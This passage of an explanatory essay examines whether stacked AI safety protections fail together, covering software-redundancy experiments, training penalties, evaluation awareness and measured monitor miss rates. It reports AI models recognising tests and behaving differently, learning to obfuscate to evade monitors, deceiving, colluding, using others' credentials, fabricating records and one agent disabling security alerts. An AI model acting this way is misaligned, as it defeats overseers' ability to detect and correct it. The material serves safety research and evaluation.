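Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to justify assuming negative covariance in a real application. Littlewood and Miller had found a negative correlation in data from one experiment, but that experiment was rather contrived, and data from a more natural one showed a positive correlation. Even so, using different methods should help somewhat. If two methods are equally reliable but differ in which cases their versions are likely to fail on, one version from each will on average fail together less often than two versions from the same method. With three equally good methods and five versions to build, it is better to build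 two versions with each of two methods and one with the third than to build three with one method and one with each of the others.

Dung and Mai suggest that researchers should often favour a less reliable technique over a more reliable one whose failures overlap with those of existing techniques. This holds only if the less reliable technique does not fail too often. Suppose a new protection fails on 10% of long documents and 90% of short ones. Its weaknesses are the reverse of A's, but the two together fail on 1.8% of cases, slightly more than two protections like A would.

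Shared testing can also reduce diversity. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how debugging makes each version more reliable but may make their failures more alike. If the developers of three monitors all work through the same list of missed cases, each monitor will improve, but cases not on the list may stay hard for all three.

### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

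The first large experiment designed to test independence was Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program from the same specification. The program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming object. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another.

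Each program had to pass 200 randomly generated tests. Knight and Leveson used a different set for each program, because a common set might have filtered out the faults that programs shared. They then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, including two on which eight failed at once. If failures had been independent, two or more would have failed together on about 127 inputs, according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), a post on a blog about software engineering research. The difference is far too large to attribute to chance, and Knight and Leveson rejected independence.

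About half of the faults they found involved more than one program. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but can fail when a computer rounds the numbers. When checking whether three points lay on a straight line, more than one student remembered that the angle between them could be zero but forgot that it could also be 180 degrees. Students at both universities made the shared mistakes, so a common teacher or classroom does not explain them.

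Using several versions still helped. On average, a single program failed on about 700 inputs per million, while a group of three that decided by majority failed on about 40. Given the programs' individual failure rates, the groups would have failed on about 1 input per million if the failures had been independent. Littlewood and colleagues note that some groups were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

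Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students objected to the experiment. They argued that its student programmers had followed no disciplined development process and that 200 acceptance tests were too few. According to *Software Fault Tolerance* (Avizienis, 1990), the proper method includes rules that keep the teams apart and explicit requirements for diversity. The critics also cited their own study, in which programmers removed 82 faults from six versions before acceptance and only one pair of those faults was identical.

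Knight and Leveson's *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990) answers that the 200 tests were only an entry check, after the students had done their own testing. Their programs also failed less often than those in the critics' experiments for which failure rates had been published. Counting identical faults does not test independence, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input, and the critics had not reported how often their programs failed together. A later NASA experiment with 20 programs from four universities, in which one of the critics took part, measured this and also rejected independence.

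The reply makes a convincing case that separate development does not guarantee independent failures. It does not settle how much a stricter process could reduce the correlation, which no experiment had tested at the time. Knight and Leveson had limited their conclusion to the one problem they studied, and did not claim that N-version programming was useless.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus have since repeated the experiment with AI coding agents, as The Shape of Code reports. Agents from five vendors wrote 69 programs from the original specification, 23 in each of three programming languages. The numbers of inputs on which at least two programs in the same language failed were:

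| Programs | Expected if independent | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Students, Pascal | 127 | 1,255 |
| AI agents, Pascal | 6 | 426 |
| AI agents, Python | 57 | 424 |
| AI agents, Rust | 6 | 424 |

The observed numbers are almost the same in all three languages, which suggests that the difficulty lay in the problem itself. The experiment does not show that AI agents are generally more prone to shared mistakes than people. The agents' programs failed less often than the students', which lowers the expected number and so makes any shared fault stand out more.

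### One event that disables several protections

A single event can also disable several protections at once, whatever case they are handling. Nuclear engineers call this a common-cause failure. In 1975, a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks and started a fire that damaged the cables of several emergency cooling systems. At Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, flooding from the tsunami left only one of the plant's emergency diesel generators supplying power. The extra generators had protected the plant against a mechanical fault in one of them, but most were exposed to the same flood.

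A simple way to estimate the effect is the beta-factor model, which Karl Fleming developed for reactor safety in the 1970s. It assumes that a share β of each component's failures comes from causes that disable every component at once, and that the rest are independent. For *n* components, the joint failure rate is approximately:

P(all fail) ≈ β*p* + [(1 − β)*p*]ⁿ

Suppose a pump fails once in 1,000 demands and β is 5%, within the 1% to 10% range engineers often use. Two pumps then fail together about 51 times in a million demands, compared with once if their failures were independent. A third pump lowers the rate only to about 50 in a million, and adding more pumps cannot bring it below β*p*.

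A single number is often too crude a summary of how failures are correlated. To match the earlier example with 5% hard cases, β would have to be about 31% for two protections but 25% for three. With β at 25%, the model would give ten protections a joint failure rate of 2.5%, but the rate in the example is 0.54%. Eckhardt and Lee similarly doubted models that describe all the dependence between programs with one correlation coefficient.

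Common-cause failures are rare, so engineers pool the records of many plants to estimate β. They also try to remove the shared causes. A National Academies report describes the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1996 guidelines on digital safety systems, which two systems can satisfy by differing in programming language, hardware, function, input signal and design, including the design team. The commission also wanted new plants to have manual controls independent of the safety computers.

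Such differences make shared failures less likely, but they do not justify assuming that failures are independent. Littlewood and colleagues point out that one physical fault is less likely to disable every sensor when systems use different sensors, but the systems' programmers may still misjudge the same situations.

A common cause of failure for AI monitors might be a logging fault that stops a model's output from reaching any of them. Testing every monitor on the same difficult prompts would not reveal the fault, because it does not depend on how difficult the prompts are.

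### When a combination helps more patients but no single patient more

A drug combination can improve results across a population even if no patient benefits from more than one of the drugs. In 2017, Adam Palmer and Peter Sorger argued that this explains the success of many cancer treatments. In their account, which they called independent drug action, each patient does as well as they would on the single drug that works best against their tumour.

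If 30% of patients respond to drug A, 40% respond to drug B, and the two responses are independent, then 42% (0.7 × 0.6) respond to neither drug and 58% respond to the combination. In a trial, the combination would clearly beat either drug alone. Yet each patient who responds could have done just as well on one drug, if the doctor had known which to choose.

The benefit of the combination also depends on how correlated the responses are. If everyone who responds to A also responds to B, the combination helps 40% of patients, no more than B alone, but it helps 70% if nobody responds to both. This is why the low cross-resistance that Palmer, Chidley and Sorger later found among the drugs of R-CHOP is valuable.

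Palmer and Sorger tested the idea with results from trials of single drugs. They gave each simulated patient a time to disease progression on each of two drugs, allowing for some correlation between the two times, and used the longer one as the patient's result on the combination. This accounted for the results of many approved combinations without assuming that any drug strengthened another. It does not rule out drugs acting together in some patients, because a trial's overall results cannot show how each patient would have fared on each drug alone.

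Combining drugs that act independently improves coverage, because more patients receive at least one drug that works. HIV treatment needs redundancy, with several drugs active against the virus in the same patient. A cancer patient who responds only to drug A is in effect on a single drug, so if the tumour becomes resistant to A, no other drug in the combination can control it.

Protections for AI can differ in the same way. Suppose a developer tests two classifiers on 100 harmful requests, 60 in English and 40 in other languages. One classifier catches all the English requests and the other all the rest. Their joint failure rate is zero, but each request is caught by only one classifier. If users find a way around the English classifier, 60 requests get through. If each classifier caught all 100, users who got around one would still be stopped by the other.

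The joint failure rate therefore measures coverage but is a poor measure of redundancy. To measure redundancy, developers need to know the share of cases that at least two protections catch. In the earlier example with three protections and 5% hard cases, this share is 94% overall but only 10% among the hard cases.

### How many trials a claim of independence needs

Assuming independence is tempting partly because it saves so much testing. A few hundred trials are enough to estimate that each of three protections fails about 10% of the time, and multiplying those rates gives a joint failure rate of 0.1%. Showing directly that the joint rate is that low takes thousands of trials.

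If the true joint failure rate is *q*, the chance of seeing no joint failure in *N* independent trials is (1 − *q*)^*N*. To claim with 95% confidence that *q* is below 1 in 1,000, developers need enough trials for this chance to fall to 5% when *q* is exactly 1 in 1,000. Solving 0.999^*N* = 0.05 gives *N* = 2,995, or about 3,000 trials without a single joint failure. Other targets scale accordingly:

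| Joint failure rate to rule out | Failure-free trials for 95% confidence | For 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 460 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,600 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 46,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 4.6 million |

If one joint failure occurs, ruling out a rate of 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence takes about 4,700 trials instead of 3,000. Protections whose true joint failure rate is exactly 1 in 1,000 will almost always fail the 3,000-trial test, because they will produce three joint failures on average. To pass reliably, protections need a true rate considerably lower than the one the developers want to claim.

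Detecting a strong correlation takes much less work. In 200 trials, the three protections in the earlier example would fail together about five times, compared with 0.2 times on average if they were independent. A small study can therefore show that the assumption of independence is badly wrong, but if it finds no joint failures, it cannot show that the joint rate is very low.

Each trial must be a case that the protections ought to catch, so 3,000 ordinary conversations do not count as 3,000 trials. 3,000 rewordings of the same few requests do not count either, because their results are not independent. Hard and easy cases must also appear in the same proportions as in actual use. If hard cases made up 50% instead of 5%, the joint failure rate in the example would rise from 2.6% to about 26%. An attacker who learned to send only hard cases would get past all three protections 51% of the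 time.

Littlewood and colleagues report that the software protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in Britain went through a statistical test of this kind. They also recommend that, to be cautious, engineers should treat a program as new after a fix and count only the failure-free trials since then, because the fix may have introduced another fault. By that rule, developers who retrain a model or adjust one of its monitors would have to restart the 3,000 trials.

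## Where training a model differs from treating an infection

Infections change under treatment and models change under training, but the arithmetic of joint failures treats the cases as fixed. The argument for giving several drugs at once depends on microbes changing through rare, random mutations, which the drugs then select. Stacked penalties will protect a model in the same way only to the extent that training resembles that process.

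### The parts of the comparison

The closest counterpart of a drug is a penalty that developers apply during training whenever a monitor flags something. The rest of the comparison fits less well.

| In an infection | Nearest counterpart in a model | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Drug | Penalty from a monitor during training | A monitor has no effect on the weights unless someone acts on its readings |
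| Pathogen population | The outputs the model might produce | One set of weights produces all of them |
| Mutation | Update to the weights | The training procedure calculates it from the score |
| Dose | Size of the penalty and number of training steps | More steps can make a fixed monitor easier to exploit |
| Resistance | Obfuscation | Training can also end with the misbehaviour gone |

The microbial population is the part of the analogy that fits model training worst. A patient carries billions of separate microbes, and treatment changes the proportions of resistant and susceptible ones. Training also makes some outputs more common and others rarer, but the outputs all depend on the same weights, so an update that changes one can change others on unrelated tasks. Susceptible microbes sometimes outgrow resistant ones after a doctor stops a drug, whereas a model's weights stay the same after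 developers stop training it.

Training also differs from drug treatment in that a penalised model may learn to work honestly, whereas a susceptible microbe can only die or stop growing.

A drug's dose has two counterparts in training, the size of the penalty and the number of training steps, and they can work against each other. A larger penalty makes a detected hack less rewarding, but more steps give the model more chances to produce a hack that the monitor misses. Safety training on chat prompts can also leave misbehaviour in other kinds of task unchanged, much as a drug can fail to reach part of the body.

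In some ways developers are more like animal breeders than doctors, since breeders choose both the environment and the traits they reward. But unlike breeders, developers using gradient descent don't have to wait for a useful mutation to appear by chance.

### Two penalties under gradient descent

Gradient descent is the usual method for adjusting a model's weights. It calculates whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the total penalty, then changes all the weights slightly to lower it.

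The coding model described earlier earns 1 point for a hack and 0.6 for an honest attempt. Suppose two monitors each subtract a penalty that depends on how suspicious the hack looks, and that two numbers in the model, *x* and *y*, control how the hack looks. The first monitor subtracts (1 − *x*)² and the second subtracts (1 − *y*)². Both numbers start at 0, so the hack earns 1 − 1 − 1 = −1.

If *x* and *y* changed at random, and each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of landing close enough to 1, both would do so together about once in a million tries. This is the multiplication argument for two drugs. But gradient descent moves both numbers towards 1 at the same time. With a step size of 0.1, each step removes a fifth of the remaining distance. After four steps the hack earns 0.66, more than an honest attempt does, and after ten it earns 0.98.

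Adding monitors barely slows this down. With ten monitors, each tied to its own number, the hack would overtake honest work after eight steps instead of four, even though a random change would get past all ten only once in 10³⁰ tries.

The result is very different if lowering one penalty raises the other. Suppose both monitors depend on *x*, and the second now subtracts (1 + *x*)². Raising *x* from 0 to 0.5 cuts the first penalty from 1 to 0.25 but increases the second from 1 to 2.25. The penalties always add up to 2 + 2*x*², so the hack can never earn more than −1, and honest work scores higher whatever the value of *x*. This conflict between penalties is the counterpart of reciprocal collateral sensitivity, and under gradient descent it can protect a model when simply having several penalties does not.

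Real models have billions of weights, which makes it more likely that some change lowers every penalty at once. Becoming honest is one such change, and learning to obfuscate may be another. The toy case cannot show which one training would reach first.

### Reinforcement learning is closer to selection

Gradient descent can lower a penalty directly only if the training procedure can calculate how each weight affects it. This is possible for a probe because a probe is a formula applied to the model's activations. An LLM judge usually returns only a score for a finished piece of text, so developers use reinforcement learning instead.

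Rarity also matters here, because training can't reward an output that the model has never produced. Suppose the model produces 1,000 hacks in each training step, and each of two monitors independently misses 1 in 100. On average, 10 hacks per step would get past each monitor, but a hack would get past both only about once in ten steps. With a third independent monitor with the same miss rate, a hack would get past all three about once in a thousand steps.

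How developers combine the monitors' verdicts also matters. If each monitor subtracts a point separately, a hack that only one catches scores 0, and a hack that both catch scores −1. Where honest attempts rarely succeed, training can then favour hacks that get past one monitor before any get past both. A virus gains resistance in the same stepwise way in a part of the body that only one drug reaches. If developers instead subtract a single point whenever either monitor flags the hack, getting past only one monitor brings no advantage, just as triple therapy was meant to leave a virus with no advantage from resisting only one drug.

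Sampled outputs still differ from mutations in two important ways. A resistant bacterium passes on its whole genome, while one successful output shifts the weights slightly and also changes the probability of similar outputs. Mutations are also random errors, whereas a capable model may reason about how developers will check its work. A single line of reasoning could affect what both monitors see, in which case the two 1-in-100 chances would not be independent.

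### Reading a monitor without training on it

Sending a sample to a laboratory does not make a patient's infection more resistant. Similarly, monitoring a model puts no pressure on it until developers retrain it, discard it or choose another model because of the results.

*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, uses an invented example to show that these responses have different effects. A developer has many ideas for training a model, and 10% of them produce an aligned one. A test passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones. If the developer trains 100 models and discards those that fail, 9 aligned and 9 misaligned models remain, so half of the remaining models are aligned.

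If the developer instead adds a penalty for failing the test, only about 10% of the resulting models would be aligned, by the post's estimate. The estimate assumes that every misaligned model that fails is a small change away from one that passes, and training would probably make that change. The 10% is a judgement about how training would go, whereas the 50% follows from the assumptions by Bayes' rule.

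The post adds that a few decent, independent detectors could be as good as one very good detector. With two independent tests of the same quality, an average of 8.1 of the 10 aligned models and 0.9 of the 90 misaligned ones would pass both, so 90% of the models that passed would be aligned. The developer would have to train about 11 models to find one that passed both tests, instead of 5 or 6 with a single test. The probabilities multiply here much as they do for microbes, because the developer is choosing among models that have not adapted to either test.

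The benefit shrinks if aligned models are rarer or the test is worse. According to the post, if only 1% of models are aligned, and they are only twice as likely as misaligned ones to pass the test, about 2% of the models that pass will be aligned. A commenter also objects that the training ideas may not succeed independently, because alignment may be easy, in which case many would work, or hard, in which case almost none would.

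In practice, developers also use earlier test results to decide what to try next, so they do not draw their models at random. The post accepts that this can lead to overfitting, but argues that the problem is much smaller than when developers train on the test. Westover and Khandelwal see a broader risk that even random drift may favour misalignment, which would make a system more likely to become misaligned the more often developers modify it.

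A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, rejects a strict division between training signals and testing signals. Ordinary training objectives already contain many imperfect measures of alignment, and some are more useful for training than for testing. But the measures that developers leave out of training determine how well they can check the result.

### When a model recognises the test

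A second test adds much only if it can detect misaligned models that the first misses. A misaligned model that recognises when it is being tested might behave well in both. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness, and it could let the model pass every behavioural test.

Suppose 20% of misaligned models recognise behavioural tests and behave well in all of them, while each test independently misses 10% of the rest. Three tests together would miss 20.1% of misaligned models, and a fourth would hardly change that. If the fourth test instead examined activations, and independently missed half of the models that recognise behavioural tests and half of those that don't, the four tests together would miss 10%.

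Bacteria cannot recognise a susceptibility test and appear susceptible to every drug until it ends. They may still grow differently in a laboratory dish than in a lung, which can mislead a doctor.

Evaluation awareness is increasing in some models, though the increase may not show in what they say unprompted. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites tests of two Anthropic models by the UK government's AI Security Institute. When the institute asked after an interaction whether it had been an evaluation, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of the evaluations and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. However, Opus 4.5 mentioned unprompted that it was being tested in 11.0% of evaluations, while Opus 4.6 did so in 2.3%.

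Anthropic said that its later model Mythos 5 had significant rates of evaluation awareness and did not always voice it. For Mythos 5.2, the company used interpretability tools to examine the model's internal states during behavioural audits. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the readings linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. But cheema points out that Anthropic said little about how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or whether it made the behaviour better or worse.

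*Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports the same trend in Chinese models, which went from almost no evaluation awareness to near the American level within a few months. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) describes a case in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because its outputs expressed evaluation awareness too often for the results to be reliable.

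### Recognition does not always make a model look safer

The clearest sign of better behaviour under test comes from a small experiment with Anthropic's Fable models. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave the models a task with a tempting shortcut. In some runs, the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. This line reduced the share of runs in which Fable 5.2 took the shortcut from 34% to 7%, but the share for Fable 5.1 fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice ran the experiment within a couple of days and calls the findings very tentative.

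Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen found a gap in the other direction. They tested whether six models respected warnings and compared the results with the models' behaviour in similar, anonymised cases from real coding work. The models voiced awareness of being evaluated in 57.0% to 83.7% of the tests and 4.6% to 23.5% of the real cases, but they did worse in the tests, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

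The difference seemed to depend on what the models thought the test measured. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly inferred that they should respect the warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material. The researchers caution that they could match tests with real cases only approximately. Still, their result suggests that to pass a test, a model must both recognise it and work out what the developers want to see, which it may get wrong.

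Anthropic tried to measure the effect more directly by suppressing the internal representations of evaluation awareness in Opus 4.6. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes the company's finding that suppressing them modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour, particularly cooperation with harmful instructions, while results on other evaluations changed little. The model may therefore be somewhat less safe in use than in tests. But Anthropic notes that the model might use its suspicion that it is being tested to recognise misuse, including in real conversations. If so, suppressing that suspicion would weaken a useful safeguard.

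Donnelly and colleagues review other studies with similarly mixed results. In some, changing a model's awareness of being tested changed its behaviour, but the size and direction of the change varied between models. In another, adding or removing statements of awareness in the reasoning of open-weight models had little or no effect on their answers. Evaluation awareness is therefore a plausible shared cause of failure, but its effect has to be measured separately for each model and test.

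### Combining behavioural tests with readings of activations

Interpretability may help check behavioural tests, because a model's activations may reveal that it recognises a test even when it does not say so. Heidari and colleagues looked for this recognition in six open-weight models, using a probe built from 16 pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt told the model that it was talking to a real user and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. They then used the probe to separate real conversations from questions in a test of honesty.

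They measured the probe's accuracy with AUROC, the probability that the probe correctly ranks a random pair of prompts, one from each group. Chance is 0.5, and the probe scored above 0.7 at the best layer of every model. Yet an LLM judge found no sign of awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's outputs, and the probe's scores hardly correlated with the judge's.

This supports using both kinds of method, since a judge that reads only text would miss most of what the probe detected. But the probe may have detected something other than recognition of a test. Real conversations and benchmark questions differ in style and subject, and a probe could separate them by these differences alone.

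Donnelly and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by training a model to reveal its own judgement. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign in its answer whenever it judged a prompt to be an evaluation, and trained it not to mention evaluations in its reasoning. Using the sign as a label, they tested ten probes and two other families of interpretability methods on the activations from before it appeared. None could reliably predict whether the sign would appear.

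The labels have limits too. When a system prompt identified the model as one that used the sign, the sign appeared on 99.7% of exam questions from MMLU, 14.8% of ordinary conversations and only 5.0% of harmful requests from HarmBench. The experiment is therefore better evidence about recognising exam questions than about recognising safety tests. Even so, developers cannot yet assume that reading a model's activations will reveal when it recognises a behavioural test.

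### Protections against an intelligent adversary

So far, the shared causes of failure have not required a model to work deliberately against its protections. If a model did so, the case for stacking might be much weaker.

Supporters of stacking compare the problem to computer security, where engineers also face intelligent opponents. These engineers rarely have an impenetrable system, so they rely on overlapping defences, safety margins and constant testing. Supporters accept that a very capable AI might defeat every protection at once, but they argue that it could not easily find out which ones were in place without setting off an alarm. Some protections also limit what the AI can do, which makes the others harder to defeat. Similarly, HIV drugs that shrink the viral population make resistance to the other drugs in the combination less likely.

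Critics reply that an intelligent adversary can make unrelated protections fail together, so how often they fail together in ordinary use would be a poor guide to the risk. *Deep deceptiveness*, an essay by Nate Soares, gives a reason to expect such joint failures. If deceiving people would help a generally capable system reach its goals, the system could arrive at deception by combining ways of thinking that each look harmless. Deception may therefore not be a separate trait that developers can find and remove.

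Whether a system knows how its protections work could matter a great deal. Suppose it gets past each of four independent protections half the time when it knows nothing about them, and 90% of the time when it knows how they work. With that knowledge, its chance of getting past all four rises from 6% to 66%, even though the protections remain independent.

Developers should not count on that ignorance. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic said in its 2026 Risk Report that models may understand their testing and monitoring better than researchers believe. If so, Anthropic says, there is less reason to be confident that they cannot exploit gaps in the monitoring. A model could understand oversight in general without knowing exactly which monitors are running and what each one misses, so keeping some of those details from it may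 help. But it is safer to test the protections as if the model knew them.

The critics' argument also depends on how capable the system is. The models in OpenAI's study often misjudged what a test was for, and a model that makes this mistake would struggle to deliberately defeat several unfamiliar protections. According to Infobae, OpenAI's audits have also caught models using other people's credentials and fabricating records. These cases show that some misbehaviour is still detectable, but not how much the audits missed.

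Protections can also fail together without any hostile intent. Infobae describes an OpenAI agent that turned off security alerts because it thought a user's instruction not to send Slack messages also covered monitoring notifications. Two monitors that relied on those notifications would both have failed, even if their methods were very different.

Against a capable adversary, the joint failure rate depends on both the protections and what the system knows and can do. Developers would need to measure that rate under deliberate attack and measure it again for each new model. The gap between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 in peralice's experiment suggests that a single release could make the old measurement obsolete.

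## Whether different alignment methods fail on the same cases

Dung and Mai judged which of seven failure modes each of seven alignment techniques is prone to, by reasoning about how the technique works. They concluded that many of the techniques share most of their weaknesses.

### Seven techniques against seven failure modes

Two of the techniques are RLHF, which trains on human ratings, and representation engineering, which changes a model's activations. The other five are:

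- Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces many of the human raters with a model that judges outputs against written principles.
- Weak-to-strong generalisation fine-tunes a strong model on the judgements of a weaker supervisor, in the hope that it will end up better than the supervisor.
- In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, and training rewards the winner.
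- Scientist AI is a proposed system that would explain observations and answer questions without pursuing goals of its own.
- In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard task into parts that weak AI systems can do, and developers train a stronger system on the combined result.

The failure modes are:

- Safety tax: the technique costs so much money or performance that developers won't use it.
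- Capability jumps: AI systems become extremely capable, or improve very suddenly.
- Early deception: a model starts pretending to share its developers' goals early in its development.
- Collusion: AI systems that should check one another cooperate to get around the checks.
- Emergent misalignment: training on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave in many other areas.
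- Hard evaluation: judging an output is not much easier than producing it.
- Dangerous generalisation: a model behaves well in training but badly in new situations.

The techniques that fit most easily into current training are prone to most of these seven weaknesses. RLHF is prone to five. It avoids the safety tax because it also makes models more useful, and it avoids collusion because people give the ratings. RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation are prone to all but the safety tax. Debate is also prone to five. The exceptions are early deception, which it might expose, and the safety tax, which is unclear for debate.

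The other three techniques have fewer failure modes. Representation engineering is prone to early deception and dangerous generalisation, and iterated amplification to the safety tax and dangerous generalisation. Scientist AI has only one clear failure mode, the safety tax, and it is uncertain whether capability jumps and collusion also affect it. Scientist AI is the only technique that avoids dangerous generalisation.

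The number of failure modes that two techniques share is a rough measure of their overlap. The last column of the table below shows the average overlap if each technique's failure modes were chosen at random, with its total unchanged.

| Pair | Failure modes of each | Shared | Expected at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF and RLAIF | 5 and 6 | 5 | 4.3 |
| RLHF and representation engineering | 5 and 2 | 2 | 1.4 |
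| Debate and representation engineering | 5 and 2 | 1 | 1.4 |

Most of the difference in overlap between these pairs comes from how many failure modes each technique has. If one technique has five of the seven failure modes and another has six, they must share at least four. Representation engineering overlaps little with debate mainly because it has only two failure modes.

Dung and Mai recommend research on combining debate with representation engineering. Under idealised assumptions, honest debaters can win even against much stronger opponents, so debate might reveal that a model is deceptive. Representation engineering needs neither human ratings nor AI systems that check one another, so it avoids the problems of collusion and of outputs that are hard to evaluate. It might also suppress the internal features that researchers have linked to emergent misalignment.

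The pair would still be exposed to dangerous generalisation. In their discussion, Dung and Mai describe representation engineering as prone only to early deception, but their table also marks dangerous generalisation, because developers who combine the technique with training may teach a model to deceive more effectively. They also say that nobody yet knows whether debate works in practice or fits into ordinary training. By the table alone, representation engineering and Scientist AI would be a better pair because they share no failure mode. But a Scientist AI would probably be much less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future.

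All of these marks are judgements rather than measurements, and Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. Their text and table are sometimes inconsistent. In the table, early deception and collusion are not failure modes of iterated amplification, but Dung and Mai write in the text that it may be prone to both, which would double its failure modes from two to four. For Scientist AI, they list capability jumps as a failure mode in the text but mark them as uncertain in the table.

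Two techniques with the same failure mode may still fail on different cases. If dangerous generalisation made RLHF fail on long coding tasks and debate fail on medical questions, each could work where the other failed. Dung and Mai also left out monitoring, so their table omits the text classifiers and probes that developers most often stack.

### Monitors miss the requests that the model answers

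Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, measured shared failures directly. The study used 647 harmful requests from three public benchmarks, each in an indirect, a direct and a blunt version. The three versions ask for the same thing but state the harm increasingly openly. One is the original request, and a language model wrote the other two. Two people checked a sample of 100 and found the same meaning in 97% and 100% of them, though they often disagreed with the intended order of the direct and blunt versions.

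Karne gave each version eight times to Gemma-4-31B-IT, an open-weight model from Google, and counted a request as answered if Gemma complied at least once. Gemma answered 12 of the blunt requests, 71 of the direct ones and 340 of the indirect ones.

Gemma refused 344 requests in blunt wording but answered them in a softer one. In these cases refusal training has failed, and only a monitor can stop the exchange. For 297 of the 344 requests, two automatic graders both rated at least one answer harmful when they compared it with the original, bluntly worded request.

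Karne tested seven monitors. Four are text classifiers that read only the request. Two are probes on Gemma's activations, and the last, Latent Guard, compares those activations with the averages for known harmful and harmless requests. Each monitor had a threshold at which it flagged 1% of 10,000 harmless requests. For the indirect wording, they performed as follows:

| Monitor | Caught when Gemma refused | Caught when Gemma answered | Ratio | Missed of the 344 |
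|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard (text) | 63% | 55% | 1.1 | 153 |
| WildGuard (text) | 63% | 47% | 1.4 | 177 |
| Qwen3Guard (text) | 55% | 26% | 2.1 | 245 |
| Attention probe | 71% | 22% | 3.2 | 259 |
| Latent Guard (activations) | 66% | 24% | 2.8 | 261 |
| Linear probe | 67% | 21% | 3.2 | 270 |
| Llama Guard 3 (text) | 26% | 4% | 6.4 | 321 |

Every monitor caught a larger share of the requests that Gemma refused than of those it did not, by a factor of 1.1 to 6.4. The best monitor caught nearly equal shares of the two groups here, but for the direct wording its ratio was 2.0.

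The two kinds of intervention often failed on the same requests. Across all three wordings, Gemma answered 22% of the requests and the attention probe missed 21%. If these failures were independent, both would occur on 4.5% of requests, but they occurred together on about 15%, more than three times as often. The exact factor depends on weighting the three wordings equally, and real users may state harmful aims openly more or less often than that.

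The result does not seem to be specific to Gemma. When Karne repeated the test of the text classifiers with Qwen3-32B, 470 requests changed from refused to answered as the wording softened, and the best classifier missed 195 of them. On average, the text classifiers also did better on refused requests than on answered ones in all eight categories of harm, so the result is not just due to Gemma answering milder kinds of request.

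### Why seven monitors did worse than one

Karne then stacked the monitors so that any one of them could block a request. All seven together missed 184 of the 344 critical requests, while gpt-oss-safeguard alone missed 153. The stack did worse because Karne held it to the same 1% false-positive rate as a single monitor.

Such a limit is a false-positive budget. Each monitor flags some harmless requests that the others pass, so seven monitors that each flag 1% of harmless requests could together flag up to 7%. Karne had to raise every monitor's threshold to bring the combined false-positive rate back to 1%, and each monitor then also caught fewer harmful requests. Developers have good reason to keep such a budget, since even a 1% rate means 10,000 false alarms in a million harmless requests.

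The best pair, WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard, shows how much of the apparent gain from stacking can come from extra false alarms. When each monitor's threshold was set to flag 1% of harmless requests, the pair missed 108 of the 344 harmful ones but flagged 1.8% of the harmless ones. gpt-oss-safeguard alone missed 116 when its threshold was lowered to flag the same 1.8%, so adding WildGuard stopped only eight more requests at that false-alarm rate. When the pair's combined false-alarm rate was held to 1%, it missed 163.

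Shared failures explain only a little of this. At the stricter thresholds, the pair would have missed 149 requests even if its two members had failed independently, only four fewer than the 153 that gpt-oss-safeguard missed alone. Of the 21 possible pairs, 15 missed more requests together than they would have if their failures were independent, but never by more than 13%.

Small differences between these totals mean little, since the 95% confidence interval for the best pair runs from 145 to 180. Between 17% and 25% of gpt-oss-safeguard's verdicts changed from one run to the next, so Karne used the majority verdict from three runs.

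The individual monitors' high miss rates matter more. If two monitors' false alarms don't overlap, each gets half the false-positive budget. The second is worth adding if the product of their miss rates at half the budget is lower than the better monitor's miss rate at the full budget. At a 0.5% false-positive rate, WildGuard missed 64% of the critical requests and gpt-oss-safeguard missed 69%. The product is 44%, the same as gpt-oss-safeguard's miss rate at 1%, so adding the second monitor doesn't help even if the failures are independent.

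Better monitors would benefit far more from stacking. Suppose two monitors each miss 5% of attacks at the full budget and 10% at half of it. If their failures are independent, splitting the budget between them cuts the miss rate from 5% to 1%. With a fixed budget, stacking is therefore least useful on cases that are hard for every monitor.

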